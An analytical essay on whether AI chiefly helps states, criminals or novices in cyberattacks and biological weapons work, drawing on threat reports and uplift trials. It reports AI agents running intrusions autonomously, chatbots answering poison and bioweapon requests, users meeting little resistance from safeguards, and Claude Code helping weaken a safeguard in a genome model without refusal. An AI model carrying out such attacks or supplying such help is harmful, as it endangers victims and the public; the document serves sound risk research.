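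Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the threat profile of the person or group, the model's contribution to the harm they asked for, and the observed or potential impact. Under this method, an attacker who builds working malicious software but has no known victim still gets a substantial score. The formula for added risk multiplies its terms instead, so an attempt that could do no harm counts as zero. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which users most deserve defenders' attention. They warn that their score does not predict whether an attack will succeed, and it is not an estimate of expected harm either.

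The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to about 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. But they also found that requests related to writing malware became less common, while requests to look up accounts inside a network and to automate the removal of data became more common. They report that more low- and mid-skill users were turning to the model during live operations, which supports the catch-up view more directly than the rise in scores does.

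Hands-on use was still rare, with only 54 of the 832 accounts using a model to move between systems inside a victim's network. Those accounts scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole set. Most attackers used AI to prepare for attacks, mainly by writing malicious software, which 560 of the accounts did.

The study also tested whether skilled attackers get the most out of AI. Technical sophistication is one of the inputs to the score, so Guru and colleagues removed it from the score before comparing the two. The correlation was 0.28, which means differences in sophistication account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of hacking methods an attacker used had a similarly weak correlation, at 0.27.

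This is decent evidence that a low-skilled attacker can use a model dangerously. It does not show that low-skilled attackers do as much damage as skilled ones, because much of the score reflects what attackers asked the model for and what harm might have resulted.

GTG-1002, a state-linked group, got the top score of 100, and Guru and colleagues call it the highest-risk attacker they had observed. It used 30 hacking methods, more than the median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score mainly to the framework that let Claude carry out one stage of the attack after another. Supporters of the catch-up view can reasonably answer that anyone can now download frameworks of this kind.

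Guru and colleagues anonymised the accounts and give no breakdown by state affiliation, so the study does not show whether states or others were behind the rise. The size of the rise does make it less likely that state-linked groups produced all of it. If the accounts divided evenly between the two halves of the year, the rise amounts to more than 90 additional accounts at medium risk or above. That is a lot for state-linked groups to hold, although a single group can hold several.

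### Google's findings from May to November 2026

Google's investigators draw partly on their work for victims of break-ins, so they can see attacks that did not use Google's own model. Over six months, they reported three firsts or near-firsts by attackers they did not link to a government.

In May, Google described a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI, the first such case it had identified. The program used a flaw unknown to the maker of a popular tool for managing computer systems, and it got past the tool's two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. Several prominent criminal groups were working together and planned to use the exploit on a large scale. Google told the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

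Google's analysts had "high confidence" that the criminals had used a model, though probably not Gemini. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity rating, both typical of AI-written programs. These details are better evidence that a model wrote the exploit than that it found the flaw. Google has a separate reason to suspect that a model found the flaw, which was a mistake in the targeted program's logic. Language models are good at finding such mistakes, and conventional scanners tend to miss them. Although the exploit was a zero-day, its power was limited because the attacker still needed a valid username and password.

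Google's next findings, published in September, included a credential theft that a suspected criminal planned, built and carried out in less than six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) explains that the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built a team of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents fixed their own technical problems and compromised thousands of third-party credentials. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* associates that scale and speed with larger, better-resourced groups. The six hours appear to exclude the initial break-in, which may have been the hardest part.

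John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to" (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). This makes sense because a thief who has copied the data before anyone reacts has less reason to care about being discovered afterwards.

In November, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack in which AI carried out the entire intrusion without human involvement. GTG-1002's operators, by contrast, had still approved the important steps. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system of agents that watches for security updates to widely used software, identifies the flaw each update fixes, then writes and launches an attack. Data on the attackers'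 server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

Google named no group or state. It inferred from comments in the code that the attackers spoke Russian, but a Russian intelligence officer could have written those comments as easily as a criminal. The choice of targets looks more like opportunism than espionage, but this is weak evidence. The case shows that attackers have achieved full automation, but it cannot show that non-state attackers did so first unless investigators establish who was responsible.

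Full automation also has drawbacks. The tools sacrifice stealth for speed, so they leave conspicuous traces, and many AI-written attacks don't work. The makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, repaired two flaws on 21 October. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most were useless. Still, the number of zero-days that Google saw attackers exploit reached 22 in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in 2026 and a monthly average of eight in 2025. The count does not separate states from criminals, or attacks that used AI from those that did not.

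State-linked groups were also improving. Google found in May that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test ways of exploiting them. Other attackers experimented with a collection of more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases that steers a model towards expert-like reasoning. If everyone improves, criminals can reach the level states had in 2025 and still be behind states today.

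### Whether reach amounts to strategic harm

The title of Townsend (2026), *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, sums up the catch-up view. People who think states still lead can accept that claim, because reach is different from strategic harm. Reach is how many organisations an attacker can get into and how quickly, while strategic harm is damage to a country's ability to defend or govern itself, which depends on what the attacker takes and who can use it. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole payment cards. GTG-20006 stole the workings of a drone's vision system during a war in which its government was fighting. The two may have been equally good at breaking in, but a criminal with the same drone files would have had to find a buyer before the files could affect the war.

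The reply works well against the criminal cases. Criminals look for data they can sell quickly or use for extortion, and extortion reveals the theft to the victim, whereas spies often do the most harm while they are undetected.

The reply is less convincing as a prediction, because most criminals avoid strategic targets for lack of profit, and AI has made those targets easier to reach. Many intelligence services would be interested in the airline's passenger records, and a criminal could sell them to one. If the claim about car chargers is true, extortionists would have had some control over equipment in people's homes. Some attackers also have political motives, which weakens the reply further. The hacktivist was not looking for a buyer, and took information on the political opinions of people in Europe's party systems. A more destructive person with the same tools might have wiped a party's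 records in the week before an election.

A developer needs to know how much harm its model adds, and AI can add more harm through other hackers even if states remain the most harmful overall. As an invented example, suppose that AI raises a state-linked group's chance of success from 50% to 60%, and each success does $100 million of harm. AI then adds $10 million of expected harm per attempt. If AI also raises a lone operator's chance from 2% to 20%, with $5 million of harm per success, it adds only $0.9 million per attempt, but 12 such attempts would add more harm than one by the state-linked group. The state-linked figure could be far too low, however, since a single theft of weapons designs could do much more than $100 million of harm.

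Evidence up to November 2026 largely supports the view that criminals and lone operators have caught up in carrying out attacks. Criminals and at least one lone operator have run fast, heavily automated campaigns against many victims, and the remaining differences in speed are small. The evidence does not show that they cause comparable strategic harm, since no published criminal case involving AI matches GTG-20006's thefts from Ukraine's drone suppliers and European institutions. A developer that concentrated on state-linked groups because of this difference would be relying on criminals and hacktivists to keep choosing less dangerous targets.

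## The case that novices are the main biological concern

AI has helped hackers mainly by supplying skills and labour they lacked. Many people who work on biological risk fear that it could do the same for someone who wants to make a biological weapon but has never worked in a laboratory. OpenAI raised this possibility in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out everyday tasks for its users. Its safety researchers found that the tool could potentially help novices create biological threats, according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...*.

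### The argument from numbers

Almost everyone lacks the skill to make a biological weapon. A tiny share of people want to kill on a massive scale, and there is no obvious reason that only people with laboratory training would want to. Most would-be mass killers therefore could not make such a weapon, and their lack of expertise is one of the main things stopping them. A model that supplies this expertise removes that obstacle, whereas a virologist already knows much of what it would provide. If so, most of the risk that AI adds comes from novices.

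The Frontier Model Forum points out that AI can lower barriers to biological misuse without advancing biology, as long as it reduces the expertise people need to use what biologists already know how to do.

Some invented numbers show how strong the argument can be. Suppose that a million people have the necessary skills and a billion do not, and that one person in ten million in each group would attempt a catastrophic attack. That gives 100 would-be attackers among the novices and, on average, 0.1 among the skilled. If AI raises a skilled attacker's chance of success from 20% to 50%, it adds 0.03 expected successful attacks. If it raises a novice's chance from zero to one in a thousand, it adds 0.1, more than three times as many.

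But in this example, novices dominate only if AI raises each novice's chance of success by more than three in 10,000. A model could teach a novice a great deal of biology without raising the chance that much, because someone who knows only half of what the job requires will still fail. No trial could measure a probability so small, and no ethics board would allow one, so researchers instead test whether AI makes novices better at harmless tasks that resemble parts of the work.

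### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest such test between June and August 2025 in a wet lab, a laboratory for hands-on work with biological materials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 153 participants, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

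A computer program randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the automatic filters that block harmful requests or answers, so the trial measured what the models could contribute, not how well the companies guarded them.

Participants attempted five tasks. Three of them, which the team calls the core tasks, were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Together, these stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The team chose a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They received a goal for each one and a fully equipped laboratory, and had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The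 scientists who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary, gives the success rate for each task:

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
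| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The team had announced in advance that its main measure would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (P = 0.759). The P value means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

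Only nine participants across the two groups finished, so the trial can rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances of finishing by three-quarters or more than doubling them. Two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

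In a companion study, biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. At 27%, about 21 people with AI would have completed the core tasks, but only four did. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices could do this work with a model's help, though they may have been right about how much the model helps. Their predictions imply that the AI group would finish at 2.25 times the rate of the internet group, which is inside the confidence interval.

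The rest of the data point towards a small benefit. The team broke the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each of 21 steps. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The overall difference in success rates on that task narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%), but that comparison is less trustworthy because it leaves out people who gave up, and AI may have affected who gave up.

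After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. Using the same model, they estimated a gain of about 1.3 times for the whole core sequence. The trial therefore gives no sign that small gains on each task multiply into a large gain over a long project, though in principle they could.

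The completion rates also show how much novices vary in ability. Only people who had succeeded at growing cells could try to produce a virus. If success at producing a virus were unrelated to success at assembling DNA, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have done both. The actual rates were two to three times higher, probably because a few capable people did well at everything. This matters for the argument from numbers, in which the danger comes from the most able and persistent members of a huge pool, because an average over 77 people may hide AI's effect on such people.

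The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or acquire materials without attracting attention, and they didn't have to combine the tasks into a single project. Some tasks were also simpler than their real equivalents. But a real attacker could take years, study at home and ask other people for advice, which the rules forbade. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models, helped fund the trial. The funders had no authority over the design, and they would have had little room to influence the result because the team registered its main outcome in advance and kept the assessors blind.

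### A smaller trial at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons and research laboratory. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, a task that takes about three days. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. Three people with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one person without it.

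If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. Everyone who failed could try again, after which four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the internet group, but it describes only two successes, one on the first attempt and one on the second. Staff also helped people who got stuck. The pilot is as compatible with AI having no effect as it is with the Active Site result.

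The team's observations of how people used the models are more useful. The team first tried a version of ChatGPT that used video and speech, expecting untrained people to prefer it. Volunteers found it distracting, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The later text-based model did not make this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

### Novices at a computer

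Novices gain much more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested this with eight sets of difficult biology problems. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that tests and supplies data for AI models, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus several models. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, worked on coding and design problems, each under one of these two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

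Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Its 95% confidence interval is 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. In a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 27.7%, experts 22.2% and novices without AI 5.1%. On a set about human pathogens, the corresponding scores were 41.3%, 31.0% and 10.4%. Experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with AI. The experts could search the internet but could not use AI, and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. With the same models or more time, they might well have outscored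 the novices on the other sets too.

On many of the tests, models working alone outscored novices who used them. In molecular biology, for example, a model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices who could consult models. This suggests that novices sometimes overruled correct answers or failed to ask for them. They would often have scored higher by copying the model's answers.

AI helped on every set except one, in which participants received a published paper that contained much of what they needed. Those without AI scored 58.2% on that set, and those with it scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper let participants read for the answers instead of searching for them. If they are right, part of AI's value to novices is in finding the right source, and AI helps them less once they have it. However, the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions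 on this set, so the result is weak evidence.

About 90% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues infer that safeguards hardly impede this kind of use. That seems fair for the models and questions they tested, but a virology exam question is easier to mistake for legitimate work than a request for a weapon.

Models can also operate specialist software on a novice's behalf. Biologists use programs to predict how a protein will behave or to design a new one, and these programs usually require training. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested whether agents built on seven models could choose and run such programs. Many of the models were right about 80% of the time when asked which program performs a given function.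 Many scores fell to between 30% and 70% when the question described a design goal and the agent had to work out what kind of program was needed.

The agents could usually start the two programs that Lee and colleagues had them operate, and often finished a simple exercise, but most could not do so every time. The researchers also varied the amount of biology in the instructions to imitate users with more or less knowledge. More detail helped the agents on one exercise but made them do worse on another. At this early stage, knowledgeable users have no dependable advantage over novices, as we would expect if the argument from numbers is right.

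The study does not show that a novice could design anything dangerous. It involved no human participants or laboratory work, and Lee and colleagues did not check whether the designs would function. They imagined a user who had never used these programs but had a background in the life sciences, which is well above a complete beginner's level of skill. The strongest commercial models refused many of the riskier requests, or filters blocked them. Models that anyone can download did about as well on the easier exercise, but it was too easy to show how far behind they might be.

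### Why the screen and the bench disagree

Novices gained a lot in Zhang and colleagues' study but little in Active Site's. Better models cannot explain the difference, because both teams used models from mid-2025, including several of the same ones.

Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions. Each question already contains the right technical terms and relevant details, so a novice can pass it to the model and get a useful answer. At the bench, a novice who doesn't recognize a problem with a dish of cells won't ask the model about it. Novices are also less likely than experts to notice the model's mistakes. In the Active Site trial, the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

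Some laboratory skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The two groups experienced similar frustration and effort, so the AI users' disappointment was probably with the AI rather than the difficulty of the work.

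Participants may also have used the models badly. They had received four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. However, people who used the models more heavily were not significantly more successful at growing cells, which weakens this explanation.

Newer models have overtaken every model in these studies. Los Alamos used one from 2024, and even the GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 models in RAND's June 2026 report are no longer the latest. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that current AI could do. Progress is unlikely to help equally with every obstacle. A better model can stop giving people the wrong DNA sequences, but it is less clear that it can stop a novice from contaminating a dish of cells, though one that could watch through a camera and interrupt might. Active Site intends to repeat the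 trial as models improve. Until someone does, the 2025 figures are better read as a baseline than as reassurance about models in use at the end of 2026.

### How much of the barrier is hands-on know-how

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to recognise healthy cells by sight. If making a biological weapon depends on tacit knowledge, a novice will fail even if a chatbot explains every step. Romero-Severson and colleagues take roughly this view, writing that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person.

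Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that this barrier is weaker than safety assessments assume, and that relying on it creates a false sense of security. They examine the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive, along with past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. From these cases they identify what a technical project needs to succeed, and argue that a model can describe those elements in words.

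They then questioned three 2024 models about producing a live virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. If that was true of 2024 models, waiting for a future model to cross some threshold would be a mistake.

The best reply is that Brent and McKelvey assessed instructions that nobody then tried in a laboratory. Participants in the Active Site trial had newer models, a full set of equipment and 156 hours, and about one in 20 completed a simplified version of the work. The bomb-maker is a poor guide to how often people succeed, because those who try and fail rarely become case studies. Living cells, unlike explosives, can also die or become contaminated without a beginner noticing. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes a similar exchange over other alarming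 chatbot transcripts. Developers insisted the examples did not "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to do harm, and outside experts cautioned that chatbots alone do not suddenly make complex biological weapons easy to produce.

Yet the details of the Active Site trial support Brent and McKelvey more than its headline result does. The team had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge that people traditionally learn from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it without a mentor or AI. More than 80% of each group failed to assemble DNA, which involves choosing the right pieces and analysing sequences, and the models' errors hindered the novices who used AI. Missing or wrong information therefore explains some of the failures, and this is the kind of obstacle that better models are most likely to remove.

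The need for tacit knowledge probably protects against the average novice, and it did so in 2025 even when novices had AI's help. It protects less well against the rare person who keeps trying. Five people without AI completed all three core tasks within eight weeks, which shows that some novices can learn the necessary skills from videos and practice if they have a laboratory and the right materials. For such people, access to a laboratory and materials may be a bigger obstacle than technique.

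### Evidence that people are asking

The argument from numbers also assumes that some novices want to do this. The most direct evidence is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates to 25 July 2026. The newspaper found that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, beginning in the summer of 2025, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). The newspaper's sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies.

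ChatGPT answered some of the requests at a level that a high school student could follow. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers accurate. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI had rated GPT-5 as high-risk that summer because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating in the autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. OpenAI told the newspaper that it can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information.

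These requests show that the demand is real, but they are weak evidence of how many people are dangerous. According to OpenAI, most of the requests concerned poisons. A poisoner usually has a few victims in mind, so such an attack has a far lower H in the formula for added risk than a pandemic. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026) describes one user who got detailed instructions for making a toxic substance and then expressed a wish to kill their parents. The case is alarming and a good reason for safeguards, but it isn't an example of someone who wants mass death.

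Others may have been curious, or testing what the chatbot would say. Their skills are also unknown, since the high school level describes the answers, not the people who asked. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not notify the authorities, and US law does not require it to. The company says it refers users to the police when it judges the danger credible and real. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's judgement that none of these hundreds of people was a serious threat. A bill introduced in Congress in May 2026 would require AI companies to report evidence of dangerous threats.

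People planning violence do consult chatbots. *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), an October review by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, identifies at least 11 terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It examines 12 violent plots in which the planners had support from chatbots. The review also cites a test of 27 models with terrorism-related requests, in which about a third gave answers that the testers considered helpful to an attacker. These figures are strong evidence that some violent people will think to ask AI and that models will not always refuse them, but they are not a count of biological plots.

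ICCT also cites interviews in which members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, described using chatbots to make their explosives more powerful and improve their tactics. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the group has made AI part of its combat and daily operations. Pearl mentions members who asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used the motorcycles in an attack, but adds that a good book on the subject would probably have helped as much.

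In these accounts, the militants used AI to improve at kinds of attack they already knew. The number of potential biological attackers is therefore much smaller than the number of violent people with access to a chatbot, because it includes only those who would choose a slow and unfamiliar weapon over a bomb. That number could grow if models became good enough to make a biological attack look practical.

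## The case that trained scientists and state programmes matter more in biology

People who could almost make a biological weapon without AI are best placed to make one with it. They have a laboratory, they can order materials without attracting attention, and they are likely to notice when a model gives them a wrong answer. A working virologist would have little trouble with most of the tasks that defeated the novices in Active Site's trial. People who hold this view think safety work has concentrated on the wrong people. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, complain that AI companies and their advisers are fixated on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and have barely examined threats from states and terrorist groups.

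Most of the few well-known past attackers had some expertise. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons work of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, in the 1990s. US investigators concluded that a senior biodefence researcher at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. But expertise does not guarantee success. Aum's biological attacks failed despite its scientists and money, and it killed people with a nerve agent instead.

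### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

In *Who Should We Fear More*, written before chatbots were useful to biologists, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) used a mathematical model to test reasoning like the argument from numbers. In the model, an attacker must complete a chain of independent steps. The chance of completing each step rises with the attacker's "power", slowly at first, then steeply, before levelling off. Weak attackers are very common in the model and powerful ones very rare, but if an attack occurs, the expected perpetrator is a powerful one.

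This happens because disadvantages at each step multiply. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a skilled team has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step and a novice has a 30% chance, and that novices make 10,000 attempts for every one by a skilled team. Over ten steps, the skilled team succeeds 35% of the time, and a novice succeeds about six times in a million. The 10,000 novice attempts would produce an average of 0.06 successful attacks, about a sixth of the average from the skilled team's single attempt.

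A shorter chain reverses the result. Over five steps, the skilled team succeeds 59% of the time, but the novices produce 24 successful attacks between them. Sandberg and Nelson also found that weak attackers can quickly overtake strong ones as the number of steps falls. An AI agent that did half the steps for everyone would therefore shift the danger towards novices.

The model's result depends heavily on which steps remain, because the hardest step mainly limits an attacker. If one of the five remaining steps is laboratory work at which a novice succeeds only once in 10,000 tries, the novices produce 0.008 successful attacks on average, and the skilled team is far ahead again. Beginners in the Active Site trial did much better than that at laboratory work, but getting a laboratory and materials might be that hard for a real novice.

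The same finding is a reason to consider people between the two extremes, such as a biology graduate who has most of the skills but is stuck on one problem. A model that solved that problem could raise the graduate's chance of success from almost none to good, while a complete beginner given the same help would fail at the next problem.

### How AI could raise the ceiling

Biosecurity researchers used to divide the risk between two kinds of AI. Chatbots "raise the floor" by giving novices knowledge that specialists already have. Biological AI models, which learn from data such as protein structures or DNA instead of ordinary text, "raise the ceiling" by letting specialists design things they could not design before. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (2026), a research post by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the think tank GovAI, argues that AI agents are blurring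 this division. An agent can run specialist software for a novice, and the same agent can let an expert generate and test far more designs than before.

A higher ceiling affects a part of the risk formula that the argument from numbers leaves alone, the harm H. If AI makes a successful attack worse, the added risk for one class of attacker becomes

N × (p₁ × H₁ − p₀ × H₀)

where H₀ is the harm of a success without AI and H₁ the harm with it. Take a skilled team with a 20% chance of success whether or not it uses AI. If AI raises the harm of a success from $10 billion to $15 billion, it adds $1 billion of expected harm per attempt. A trial that measured only whether the team succeeded would record no uplift at all.

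In August 2026, a team of specialists at Stanford reported that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes the virus as the first organism made this way that does not exist in nature. The team used a biological AI model, not a chatbot, so the result is not evidence about Claude or ChatGPT.

The experiment in the GovAI post is better evidence about the minimum expertise needed. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Claude Code to weaken a safeguard in Evo 2, a public model trained on genomes. It took her a weekend and about $760, and she received no refusals or questions about the purpose of the work from Claude. A co-author with the relevant expertise had needed several weeks for a similar result, though he lacked code that other researchers later published. The change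 clearly improved Evo 2's predictions on the data she had used, but its effect on new data was not statistically significant (P = 0.10). Righetti and colleagues think the experiment created little danger because other public models already do better at the tasks that matter for misuse.

They are unsure how far this can go, because a shortage of good biological data may hold back dangerous models more than a shortage of programmers does. They estimate that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, cost around $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The database of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. If data is the main constraint, AI agents add less risk overall, but they help institutions such as government laboratories, which can run experiments to produce new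 data, more than novices, who have to rely on published data.

Governments also differ in skill. According to Bettelheim and Owens, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security experts, and 70% thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. They saw a lower barrier for "less-skilled actors and states" as the chief threat. A government with no weapons programme and few virologists might gain from AI for the same reason a novice does, but it can also buy a laboratory.

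### What tests with experts have found

Some critics of the Active Site trial argue that trials with novices will give a late warning if experts can use a new capability first. An expert knows what to ask and can check the answer, so by the time a beginner can finish a difficult project with a model's help, trained people may have benefited from that model or an earlier one for a year or more. A developer that waited for novices to succeed would meanwhile keep releasing stronger models.

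Experts plausibly benefit first, but there is little direct evidence. In January 2024 OpenAI published a test in which 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students planned parts of a biological attack, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, while students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. The critics would expect this pattern, but neither difference was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is very old by 2026 standards.

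Later models have helped experts more. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and reported trials with PhD-level biologists in the model's system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests). Biologists with AI earned about 64% of the available marks for their plans, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. In the virology trial, people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures, or mistakes serious enough to ruin a plan, compared with 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. Since people did better with the older Opus than with the newer one, differences of about one failure may well be noise. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and in a second trial the graders found no plan that both gained a great deal from AI and was likely to work.

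These trials assess written plans, and nobody seems to have published an equivalent of the Active Site trial with experts as participants. Such a trial might or might not show that AI helps experts, because they are better at carrying out a good plan but less likely to need one.

Such a trial would be awkward to run because experts vary more in skill than novices do. Randomly splitting novices produces similar groups. But a researcher three years out of a PhD and a professor with 20 years in virology are both experts, and a random split of 30 such people could easily put the stronger ones in one group. One solution is to compare each expert's performance on one task with AI and a different task of similar difficulty without it. Half of them would do the AI task first, in case practice or fatigue affected the results.

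According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside critique, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. The company now has to decide whether each new model can replace expert researchers or speed them up substantially. The reviewers want more tests with human participants and more assessment by outsiders. They note that Anthropic's newest automated test for this question appeared to date from May 2026, several models earlier.

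Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts at some highly complex biological tasks. A model that outperforms specialists at part of their job can help even people who already know the field.

### Anthropic's five cases

In September 2026 Anthropic published a threat report with evidence that people may have misused its products to develop biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knew, it was the first company to publish such evidence about its own products. The report describes five cases that Anthropic investigated, and every user was a working scientist.

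| Subject | State or institutional link | Help from Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Work planned at a military research institute | None with the grant application, which the classifier blocked. Later, editing of research papers |
| Bird flu | A credible research institution | Data analysis, study design and editing, all from weak models |
| Viruses related to smallpox | A state-associated infectious disease laboratory | A complete grant application, written in about an hour by Claude Opus 5 |
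| Animal venoms | A state-supported research programme | A catalogue of venom molecules and software for designing new ones |
| Toxins | A national research programme | Computer-based design work and quarterly progress reports |

The two cases at the top of the table worried Anthropic most. Both involved gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Scientists do this work to prepare for outbreaks, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The classifier blocked every request related to the chikungunya application. It also blocked the riskiest bird flu work on Anthropic's more capable models, so that researcher spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which cannot do expert-level biology.

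Anthropic describes the help in the bird flu case as mainly clerical. That seems to understate it, since the help included planning studies and deciding which experiments to do first. But the company knows how weak the models involved are, and a professional virologist could probably have done the work without them.

Opus 5 did more in the smallpox-related case, where it supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistical plan and a fallback. A trained scientist could have written all of this, but probably not in an hour. If the example is typical, experts mostly gain time, which matters in a programme that has more ideas than people to pursue them. Anthropic does not describe any laboratory result in the five cases that the scientists owed to Claude.

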